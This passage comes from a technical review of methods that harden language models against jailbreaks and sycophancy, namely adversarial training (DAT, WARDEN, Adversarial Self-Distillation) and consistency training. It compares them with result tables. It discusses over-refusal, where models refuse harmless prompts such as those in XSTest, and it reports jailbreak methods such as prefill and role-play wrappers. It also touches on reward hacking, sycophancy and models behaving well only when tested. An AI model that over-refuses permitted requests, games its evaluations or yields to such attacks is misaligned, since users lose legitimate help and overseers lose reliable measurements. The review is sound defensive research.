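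The inner search can also change the words themselves, but this is slow because words cannot change in small steps, so the search has to try many candidates. Perturbing embeddings allows gradient steps like those of PGD, but the resulting embeddings usually don't match any actual text. Hu and colleagues limited the number of steps but not the size of δ, so a perturbation could move the prompt away from its harmful meaning, and training would still push the model to refuse.

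### Why refusing everything minimises the loss

A language model that refuses everything never fails on D, because refusal is the right response to every request in D, whereas an image classifier that always gives the same answer gets most labels wrong. Suppose a test has 10 harmful requests, which an adversary may alter, and 90 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Right responses |
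|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10 of 100 |
| Selective | 1 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 97 of 100 |
| Answers everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 of 100 |

The first model does better than the second on the adversarial objective. A user would prefer the first model only if one harmful answer did more damage than 88 needless refusals.

The usual remedy is to add a second term to the objective for harmless requests. If this term is λ times the share of harmless requests refused, the first model's loss is λ and the selective model's is 0.1 + 0.022λ, so the selective model has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.10. Hu and colleagues penalise the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs on ordinary conversations. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) include harmless prompts in reinforcement learning for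 the same reason, to prevent a "collapse into strict refusals".

Akhondzadeh and colleagues came close to producing the first model in the table. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on refusals of altered requests, renewing the attacks after each round. After three rounds, none of 227,944 attempts on the training requests succeeded. The model then answered only 3.6% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 80.0% before training. These prompts resemble harmful ones, for example because they use the word "kill" about a computer process. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 63.5%.

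That training already included a term for harmless requests, but it was evidently too weak. Without that term, the model answered 1.2% of XSTest prompts after one round, and a model trained with Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method answered none.

### Distributional adversarial training

The first methods searched for attacks made of words. Mazeika and colleagues included one such method in HarmBench, a 2024 collection of harmful requests and attacks. In the same year, Xhonneux and colleagues searched over embeddings instead, which took orders of magnitude less computation and still protected models against attacks made of words. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of the model's inner layers. In 2025, MixAT combined searches over words and embeddings.

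Hu and colleagues argue that these methods improve the inner search but neglect the outer average. The training requests cover few of the ways to phrase a harmful aim, so a trained model may resist an elaborate attack yet answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. Image training has a similar shortage of data and a similar remedy. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates new prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage.

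1. Take 100 harmful requests, each with an answer that complies.
2. Give the diffusion model each answer and let it generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to it.
3. Try the prompts on the model under training, and keep the 16 per request that a judge model rates as most effective.
4. Perturb the embeddings of each kept prompt to raise L_adv, then update the parameters to lower L_adv and the penalty on ordinary conversations.

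A theorem supports the idea. If the absolute value of the loss never exceeds M, and the distributions of generated and natural prompts differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give any event), then the average worst-case losses on the two differ by at most 2Mε. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. But L_adv is unbounded, and measuring ε would require the true distribution of prompts, which is unknown.

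Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 other harmful requests with five kinds of attack. An attack succeeds on a request if the judge rates at least one answer as harmful. CAT is the embedding method of Xhonneux and colleagues.

| Model and training | Success of diffusion-generated prompts | Success of any attack | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
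| CAT | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| MixAT | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 99% | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| CAT | 92% | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| MixAT | 75% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| DAT | 14% | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

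On Llama, attacks succeed less than half as often against DAT as against the best earlier method, and DAT answers about as many XSTest prompts. The perturbations matter too, since without them random variations of the wording still succeed on 88% of requests (fifth row).

The effectiveness of the generated prompts also affects robustness. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts per request instead of the 16 most effective, the share of requests for which the model resisted the diffusion-generated prompts fell from 78% to 39%, at equal compliance with harmless requests. Training on just one effective prompt per request gave 46%.

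However, almost all of DAT's advantage comes from one attack, which uses the same kind of generator as the training. On Llama, the other four attacks had success rates of 13% or less against CAT and 8% or less against DAT. As with images, a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues later attacked the released Qwen model again, they succeeded on 44% of requests, up from 18%. Most of the increase came from their stronger version of an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request. It succeeded on 35% of requests, where Hu and colleagues had reported none.

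### Reweighting towards high losses

DAT changes which prompts enter the average. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) propose in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the prompts and changes their weights. It is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, in which an adversary may shift weight between training examples within a limit. The example with loss L_i gets a weight proportional to

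$$e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$$

The weight is concentrated on the highest losses when λ is small and becomes nearly equal across examples as λ grows. The constant κ keeps the calculation stable. The radius ε limits the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. In a batch of nine easy examples and one hard one, a radius of 0.1 lets the hard example's weight rise from 10% to about 26% if κ is negligible.

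WARDEN can be added to any method that computes a loss per example. Zhang and colleagues tried it with CAT, with MixAT and with CAPO, another method from Xhonneux and colleagues. CAT trains on a separate set of harmless requests to prevent blanket refusal. CAPO has no such set and only discourages departures from the original model's answers to the harmful prompts. The tests used 40 harmful requests under four kinds of attack and 40 simple harmless queries, so one query is worth 2.5 points. The table shows results for the version of WARDEN that recomputes λ at every step, except where λ is marked as learned along with the model's parameters.

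| Model and base method | Average attack success, before → after | Harmless queries answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, λ learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT, λ learned | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

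Attack success fell in every row, but in two of them the model also began to refuse many simple harmless queries. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Llama case as an exception, although compliance with harmless queries fell further on Zephyr. Zephyr's training included no set of harmless requests, which may explain the drop, since no term in the loss offset the heavier weights on hard attacks. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral answered almost as many harmless queries after CAPO, which also used no such set, and Llama refused many after CAT, which did use one.

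The gains also depend on how training sets λ. On Mistral with CAPO, a fixed λ of 5 gave an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. Learning λ from the same starting value gave 36.9%, and recomputing it gave 20.6%. A radius much above 0.1 made attacks more successful again, perhaps because a few extreme examples dominated training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting cannot help with attacks unlike the training prompts.

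### Refusing at the start and recovering later

Akhondzadeh and colleagues identify a different weakness, in the outer step. Training on a refusal adjusts the next-token probabilities only after the prompt and each partial version of that refusal, so it gives no direct signal about how to continue an answer that has begun to comply. A model may therefore learn to open with a refusal without learning to correct an unsafe answer it has already begun.

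They prove that the training loss can fail to determine whether a model returns to refusing after it begins to comply. Suppose a model begins a certain compliant opening with probability 0.1%, and training never evaluates any text that follows it. Two models can then assign the same probabilities everywhere else and have the same training loss, although one always returns to a refusal after that opening and the other never does. Their overall refusal rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The proof lets the probabilities after each partial text vary independently, which the shared parameters of a real network do not allow, so it does not predict how a trained network will behave.

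#### The method

Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) collects its training signal from answers that the model writes under attack:

1. Attack the current model and keep the altered prompts that succeed.
2. Let the model answer these prompts, and select the answers that a judge rates as harmful.
3. At every token of such an answer, compare the model's next-token probabilities with those that a frozen copy gives after the plain request and the same partial answer.
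4. Update the model to reduce the KL divergence between the two.
5. On harmless prompts, apply the same penalty between the model and its frozen copy, to limit other changes.

The frozen copy often favours a return to refusal, even in the middle of a harmful answer. For Llama, Akhondzadeh and colleagues strengthened this tendency by giving the copy an instruction to refuse. They also prove that if the divergence between the copy and the trained model over the rest of the answer is K, their probabilities of recovering differ by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, if the copy recovers 90% of the time, the trained model recovers at least 80% of the time. The guarantee is weak if the copy rarely recovers.

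#### Results

The next table uses 100 harmful requests that did not appear in training. All rows come from the same test procedure, which gives higher XSTest figures for the original models than Hu and colleagues reported.

| Model and training | Success of any attack | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
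| ASD, five rounds | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| DAT, then two rounds of ASD | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| ASD, seven rounds | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

On Llama, ASD cuts attack success from 47% to 8%, while the model answers harmless prompts at about the same rate. On Qwen, part of the gain may come from refusing more prompts of all kinds. The comparison favours ASD in other ways. ASD trained on the same kinds of attack as the test, while DAT's training prompts came from only one of them. Half of the harmless prompts in ASD's Llama training were chosen because they resemble harmful ones, and XSTest measures how models respond to such prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also picked the seventh Llama round because it had the lowest attack success on the test requests, and by the tenth round attack success had risen back to 16%.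 Each result comes from a single training run.

To test recovery, they forced answers to begin with the first words of a compliant one. Without a forced opening, both Qwen models almost always refused. After eight forced tokens, the DAT model no longer refused directly, while the ASD model still refused a substantial share of the time. But the DAT model seldom went on to give harmful help, and mostly stopped at once or repeated itself.

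The advantage did not carry over to Llama. After eight forced tokens, both models gave harmful answers 9% of the time, and the DAT model refused outright in 16% of cases, compared with 6% for the ASD model. There is therefore good evidence from one model that refusal training can fail to teach recovery, but the evidence that ASD teaches it is mixed.

The surrogate loss rewards one particular refusal, although any refusal would do for the task, so a model can satisfy the loss with almost no variety in its answers. In 100,000 sampled answers to plain harmful requests, the DAT version of Qwen gave one identical answer 99.66% of the time, whereas no single answer made up more than 0.01% of the ASD version's answers. Compared with the original model, the DAT version was more likely to give its stock refusal and far less likely to give differently worded refusals.

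### Over-refusal within one model and across models

A model's over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that it refuses. The rate depends heavily on the prompts. Most of the models in the WARDEN tests answered at least 90% of the simple queries, while the adversarially trained models that Hu and colleagues tested answered about half of XSTest's harmless prompts or fewer. A rate on XSTest measures how well a model separates harmful requests from those that merely look harmful, and does not predict how often a model will refuse ordinary users.

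After five rounds of ASD, Qwen refused 64% of harmless prompts with figurative language, up from 4% before training, and 68% of those that used a dangerous word in a harmless sense, up from 8%. Robustness and over-refusal developed together over the rounds.

| Rounds of ASD | Qwen, any attack | Qwen, XSTest answered | Llama, any attack | Llama, XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
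| 1 | 90% | 70.0% | 93% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 22% | 25.6% | 34% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 14% | 31.2% | 23% | 56.8% |

Ordinary safety training can also make models refuse harmless prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that resembled them rose together. Two of the models ended up refusing over 90% of the harmful prompts, and refusals of the harmless ones passed 20%.

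Lu and colleagues' explanation is that a training step on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes have similar gradients, so training the model to refuse the harmful ones also trains it to refuse the lookalikes. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds that, on a lookalike, the gradient from harmful examples aligns more closely with the gradient towards refusing than with the one towards helping. Both groups train the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, and report less over-refusal without a loss of safety. If these results hold, safety training does not inevitably cause this much over-refusal.

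*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) audited 21 open-weight models for over-refusal and harmful compliance (the share of harmful prompts that receive an unsafe answer). The correlation between the two rates was −0.03, which at first seems to contradict the link between them. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
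| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The audit is good evidence that a high refusal rate does not make a model safe, since Airavata refuses harmless prompts more often than the other four models and still answers more than a tenth of the harmful ones. A model can do well on both measures, as Qwen does, at least on prompts that nobody has optimised against it. Al Hasan and Biswas used fixed prompts from public benchmarks, so their harmful compliance rate is not a worst-case error. The original Qwen2.5-14B, from the same family, complied with every request when Hu and colleagues attacked it.

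But the correlation cannot show what one training method does to one model. The 21 models differ in their data, their developers and their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and these differences can hide a trade-off within each model. Suppose four models have over-refusal and harmful compliance rates of 5% and 5%, 5% and 15%, 15% and 5%, and 15% and 15%. The correlation between the two rates is zero, but more safety training could still make every model give fewer harmful answers and refuse more harmless requests. The estimate is also imprecise. With only 21 models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, and it assumes independent observations, which models from the same family are not.

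Measuring the effect of adversarial training requires testing the same model before and after. Hu and colleagues found that every adversarial training method that perturbed embeddings or activations reduced the share of XSTest prompts answered by 20 to 36 percentage points on both models.

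## Consistency training of language models

Most adversarial training of language models pushes the model towards a refusal chosen in advance. Consistency training instead takes the target from the model's own behaviour. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, apply it to models that respond well to a plain prompt but badly once someone adds text to it. Besides jailbreaks, they study sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. The procedure has four steps:

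1. Take a plain prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4".
2. Record the model's own answer, here B.
3. Wrap the prompt in a cue that should make no difference, such as a statement that the user likes answer A.
4. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the wrapped prompt.

For a jailbreak, the plain prompt is a harmful request, the recorded answer is a refusal, and the wrapper might be a role-playing scenario.

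### Matching answers or activations

Chua and colleagues introduced the output version in 2024 under the name bias-augmented consistency training. Write x for the plain prompt, x̃ for the wrapped one and π₀ for a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss is the cross-entropy on the recorded answer y:

$$L_{\text{out}}=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,\tilde x,\,y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,x)$$

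Here y_t is a token of the answer and y_{<t} is the text before it. Averaged over many recorded answers, this loss equals the KL divergence from π₀(·|x) to π_θ(·|x̃) plus a constant. It is therefore a consistency penalty, but the output on the plain prompt is held fixed, so the model cannot lower the loss by giving every prompt the same answer.

The activation version, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares the model's internal state on the two prompts. For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. With h_{t,l} for this list at token t after layer l, the loss is

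$$L_{\text{act}}=\operatorname{mean}_{t,l}\ \big\|h^{\theta}_{t,l}(\tilde x)-h^{0}_{t,l}(x)\big\|^2$$

The loss does not use any answer. It is a mean over all layers, but only over the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable.

Before training, they checked whether matching activations could help. They copied the activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied activations at only a single layer, it did so 65% of the time.

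### Effects on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off. They compared consistency training with two baselines. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the answer to the plain prompt relative to the model's current answer to the wrapped prompt. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on "stale" answers, which come from an older model.

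The sycophancy training data were multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and the test used MMLU. Each cell shows the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy without any suggestion.

| Model | No training | Stale answers | DPO | Activation version | Output version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.8% / 52.8% | 72.0% / 60.9% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.7% / 61.6% |
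| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 70.3% / 77.3% | 71.9% / 77.2% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 80.0% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 64.0% / 65.3% | 66.1% / 65.3% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 74.0% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 73.0% / 79.7% | 72.5% / 82.9% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 79.5% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 81.4% / 66.4% | 73.0% / 89.6% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

Both versions reduced sycophancy by about 10 points or more on the Gemma models, and by much less on Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with. In Irpan and colleagues' results, the activation version lowered MMLU scores by more than two points on two of the models, while the output version never lowered them by more than 1.2. They nevertheless write that the activation version tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU.

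For jailbreaks, they wrapped HarmBench requests and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. The next table gives the average success rate on two sets of attacks, then the average share answered of two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, one of them XSTest.

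| Model | No training | Stale answers | DPO | Activation version | Output version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47% / 83% | not run | 12% / 76% | 19% / 82% | 9% / 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58% / 84% | not run | 8% / 81% | 19% / 85% | 10% / 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% / 94% | 11% / 83% | 22% / 89% | 58% / 95% | 27% / 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% / 95% | 12% / 77% | 10% / 81% | 47% / 97% | 15% / 91% |
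| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% / 94% | 13% / 85% | 6% / 74% | 38% / 88% | 6% / 75% |

The output version defends much better, but it also makes Gemini refuse many harmless prompts. The activation version barely changes how often the Gemma models answer harmless prompts, but it gives the newer models little protection. Irpan and colleagues included no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the training data, and they expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal. The test used only 191 harmless prompts, so differences of a few points may be noise.

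The two versions work differently inside the model. Training on outputs pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart. Training Gemini with both losses did no better than training it with the output loss alone.

#### Fresh and stale targets

Irpan and colleagues argue that self-generated targets avoid two problems with fixed datasets. If a developer changes its guidelines, training on old answers teaches the model an outdated policy. Old answers may also come from a weaker model and make the new model worse.

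The sycophancy results strongly support the second point. The stale answers in those experiments came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on them cut Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. The jailbreak results are mixed. The stale answers in that case came from the previous generation of the same model family. They protected Gemma 3 4B better than its own answers did and left Gemini more willing to answer harmless prompts, but MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with fresh answers. Training on answers from a much weaker model is clearly harmful, but answers from a recent predecessor may work nearly as well as the model's own.

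The point about guidelines doesn't depend on an experiment, but regenerating the targets updates the policy only if the model already follows the new guidelines on plain prompts.

### Training on answers to the wrapped prompt

The output version trains on text that the model writes after the plain prompt, so it never corrects what the model actually writes after the wrapped one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, reverse this. The model answers the wrapped prompt, and the frozen copy, which sees the plain prompt, scores each token of that answer:

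$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,\tilde x,\,y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\,|\,x,\,y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,\tilde x)$$

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the copy gives it 0.01, δ_t is 4.4, and training makes that token less likely. "On-policy" means that the current model generates the answers, so they change during training.

On average, the sum of the δ_t equals the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the output version. Suppose the copy complies with a plain harmful request 0.1% of the time and the model complies with the same request when wrapped 10% of the time. If we class each answer only as compliance or refusal, the divergence is 0.10 in the output version's direction and 0.37 in the on-policy direction. The on-policy loss is more sensitive to answers that the copy would almost never give.

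Han and colleagues tested three models on each task. For sycophancy, they trained on 14,222 pairs of prompts made from about 5,000 questions. For jailbreaks, they trained on 100 HarmBench requests and tested on 100 others. They also trained a separate language model to attack each defended model, rewarding it for prompts that drew out harmful answers.

| Failure rate | No training | Output version | On-policy version |
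|---|---|---|---|
| User's wrong answer chosen, average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Fixed jailbreaks, Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| Fixed jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% |
| Trained attacker, Qwen3-4B | about 97% (average of all three) | 12% | 0% |
| Trained attacker, Qwen3-8B | about 97% (average of all three) | 4% | 1% |

The trained attacker is the most informative test, since the two methods perform almost equally against fixed jailbreaks. However, the paper gives conflicting figures for the attacker's average success against the output version: 5% in the results section, an implied 13% in the abstract, and 87% in the introduction. The on-policy version does better whichever figure is right, but how much better is unclear.

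The on-policy version also preserved ordinary abilities much better. After jailbreak training with the output version, gpt-oss-20b scored in single digits on tests of science questions, instruction following and mathematics. Part of that drop may come from the training settings, since the output version used a learning rate ten times as high and made nine passes over the data, compared with five for the on-policy version.

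On-policy training is slower because the model has to generate new answers at every step. On-policy jailbreak training of the three models took about 16 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the output version, though on different hardware.

### Attention and intermediate layers

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, match two other parts of the model. The first is attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens. Each attention unit assigns the earlier tokens weights that add up to one, and the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) between the weights on the plain and wrapped prompts. The second is the feed-forward block in each layer, which processes each token separately. With h and h̃ for the block's intermediate activations on the plain and wrapped prompts, the loss is

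$$1-\frac{\tilde h\cdot h}{\|\tilde h\|\,\|h\|}$$

This depends only on the directions of the two lists of numbers, not on their lengths. Both losses average over layers and shared tokens.

Sycophancy was measured by how much more often a model chose an answer when the user suggested it. Averaged over five models, attention matching reduced this effect to 1.9% of its original size and feed-forward matching reduced it to 19%. Both did substantially better than the output version. Attention matching had the largest effect on jailbreaks, but the difference between it and the activation version was within the margin of error.

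Matching the prompts does not help when the attack is in the answer. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. The three internal methods had almost nothing to compare, while the output version removed all of the extra compliance that the attack caused. Gautam and colleagues also rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers up to 20 times in a row, which makes the model write increasingly distressed replies. The output version nearly eliminated these replies, but the internal methods made them worse.

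Training against one failure sometimes changed another. All figures in the next table are for Gemma 3 27B, and lower is better.

| Training | Sycophancy, relative to no training | Jailbreak success | Frustration score (0 to 10) | Extra compliance from prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy, feed-forward matching | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks, output version | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
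| Frustration, output version | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training the model to stay calm and keep helping after rejection made it far more likely to answer jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues conclude that training against one failure also reduces another when both need the same correction, but can make the other worse when they need opposite corrections.

The third row is also troubling because jailbreak training with the output version did not reduce jailbreaks at all, whereas Irpan and colleagues cut the jailbreak success rate on the same model from 76.4% to 11.0%, with requests from the same dataset (ClearHarm). The two groups used different training prompts and updated different parameters, so the method's effect may depend heavily on such choices.

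### Context that should change the answer

All of these methods rely on the added text being irrelevant. A counterexample is easy to construct from a safety fact that Han and colleagues use, that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. Suppose the plain prompt is a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes, and the wrapped prompt adds that the snack is for a 20-month-old. The recorded answer is a recipe, so consistency training would teach the model to give that recipe for the toddler. This is the same mistake as training an image classifier to keep answering 3 after the image has become a 5.

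A stated opinion can also be relevant. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% and answer B 45%, and the user reports that an expert who is right 90% of the time chose B. The probability of B should rise to 0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 88%. Consistency training would instead teach the model to keep it at 45%. The sycophancy tests above would not detect this error, because the user's suggestion in them is always wrong, so they never penalise a model for ignoring it.

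*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) includes a borderline training pair. In the plain prompt, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Cautious advice may be right both times because the money is an emergency fund, but a financial adviser should normally take a client's appetite for risk into account.

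Han and colleagues also show how to use relevant context. They gave the safety fact to the frozen copy and withheld it from the model being trained, so that the model would learn to raise the hazard unprompted. The direction of training therefore depends on a person judging which prompt produces the better answer. On safety topics absent from training, the on-policy version beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third.

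### Amplifying a fault the model already has

Even if the cue is irrelevant, the recorded answer to the plain prompt may be bad. Suppose a model misbehaves on a share b of plain prompts and a share w of wrapped ones. If training leaves the plain answers unchanged and makes every wrapped answer match its plain counterpart, misbehaviour on wrapped prompts goes from w to b. With w = 40%, it falls by 38 percentage points if b = 2% but rises by 20 if b = 60%. Irpan and colleagues avoided training on bad answers in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only the requests that the model refused in plain form.

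Africa and Mani studied consistency training on models that were not well behaved to begin with. They first fine-tuned open models to have one of four known faults. One fault, reward hacking, means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Another, emergent misalignment, is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow harmful data, such as reckless financial advice. Each table cell covers 20 runs and gives the share in which the fault became rarer, then the average change in its rate.

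| Fault | Activation version | Output version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100%, −55.2 points | 95%, −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 95%, −17.2 points | 95%, −17.5 points |
| Reliance on a misleading word in reviews | 30%, +9.5 points | 70%, −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 10%, +18.8 points | 35%, +10.0 points |

The increase in sycophancy is statistically clear for the activation version but not for the output version. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, and they often showed the same fault when answering plain prompts.

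They also suggest that consistency training suppresses erratic faults and reinforces stable ones. As evidence, they compared the training answers of a small and a large model to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where both models followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise.

Five other methods in the study have no wrapped prompt and train the model on answers that it selects, scores or revises itself. Across all the methods, including the two in the table, sycophancy became rarer in only 25% of runs. Consistency training raised it by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without instruction tuning, but left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions. Since deployed chat models have had such tuning, the risk for them may be smaller. In a broader test, however, the average score for complying with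 harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs.

### The case for a general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for self-consistency in general. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, but an agreeable answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with what the model tells a user of the opposite opinion. They propose to score answers together:

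$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big],\qquad \phi=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } R(x_1,x_2)\text{ holds and }S(y_1,y_2)\text{ fails}\\ \ \ \,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under a consistency rule, two prompts related by R should have answers related by S. For sycophancy, R holds if the prompts ask the same question but reveal different user preferences, and S requires answers with the same meaning. Other rules require the answers to differ. If two statements contradict each other, a model that calls one true should call the other false. The same form covers a model's statements about itself. For example, its stated confidence should match how often it is right.

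Their practical argument is that checking whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing the correct answer, so language models could do the checking at scale. One objection they discuss is that a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving vague answers, so they would combine the objective with ordinary training. Other objections are that strict consistency might make a model too rigid where context matters, and that it might encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

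The framework clearly describes the problem of deciding which context is relevant, but leaves it for whoever defines R to solve. It also gives the top score to two identical wrong answers. Pres and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, citing Africa and Mani, and say they do not want models to be perfectly consistent. Their case is strongest for adding consistency to training that already produces mostly correct plain answers.

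### Comparison with adversarial training

| | Adversarial training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | Usually a refusal chosen in advance | The model's answer to the plain prompt |
| Search for attacks | Repeated as the model changes | None during training |
| Attacks unlike those in training | Weak for early methods, better with generated prompts | Good in some tests, absent or reversed in others |
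| Fall in XSTest prompts answered | 20 to 36 points | 0 to 12 points (output version) |

Consistency training still depends on an earlier search for attacks. Irpan and colleagues selected jailbreaks that had already worked on the model, and Han and colleagues took theirs from a public collection of successful attacks. The training loss averages over these attacks rather than taking the worst case.

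The smaller fall on XSTest is encouraging, but it was measured on different models, with fewer prompts and a different judge. The attacks were also easier to resist. Hu and colleagues counted a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeded, while Irpan and colleagues counted each jailbroken prompt separately, which gives lower failure rates.

Readers therefore have to compare the two approaches across papers. In their main experiments, Irpan and colleagues use DPO and stale answers as baselines, while Han and colleagues and Gautam and colleagues mostly compare forms of consistency training with one another.

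Akhondzadeh and colleagues came closest to a head-to-head test when they compared distributional adversarial training with Adversarial Self-Distillation. The first uses a fixed refusal as its target, while the second takes its target from a frozen copy of the model, much as on-policy consistency training does. Adversarial Self-Distillation did better on Llama, but both methods search for attacks and the test conditions favoured Adversarial Self-Distillation, so the consistency target may explain only part of its advantage.
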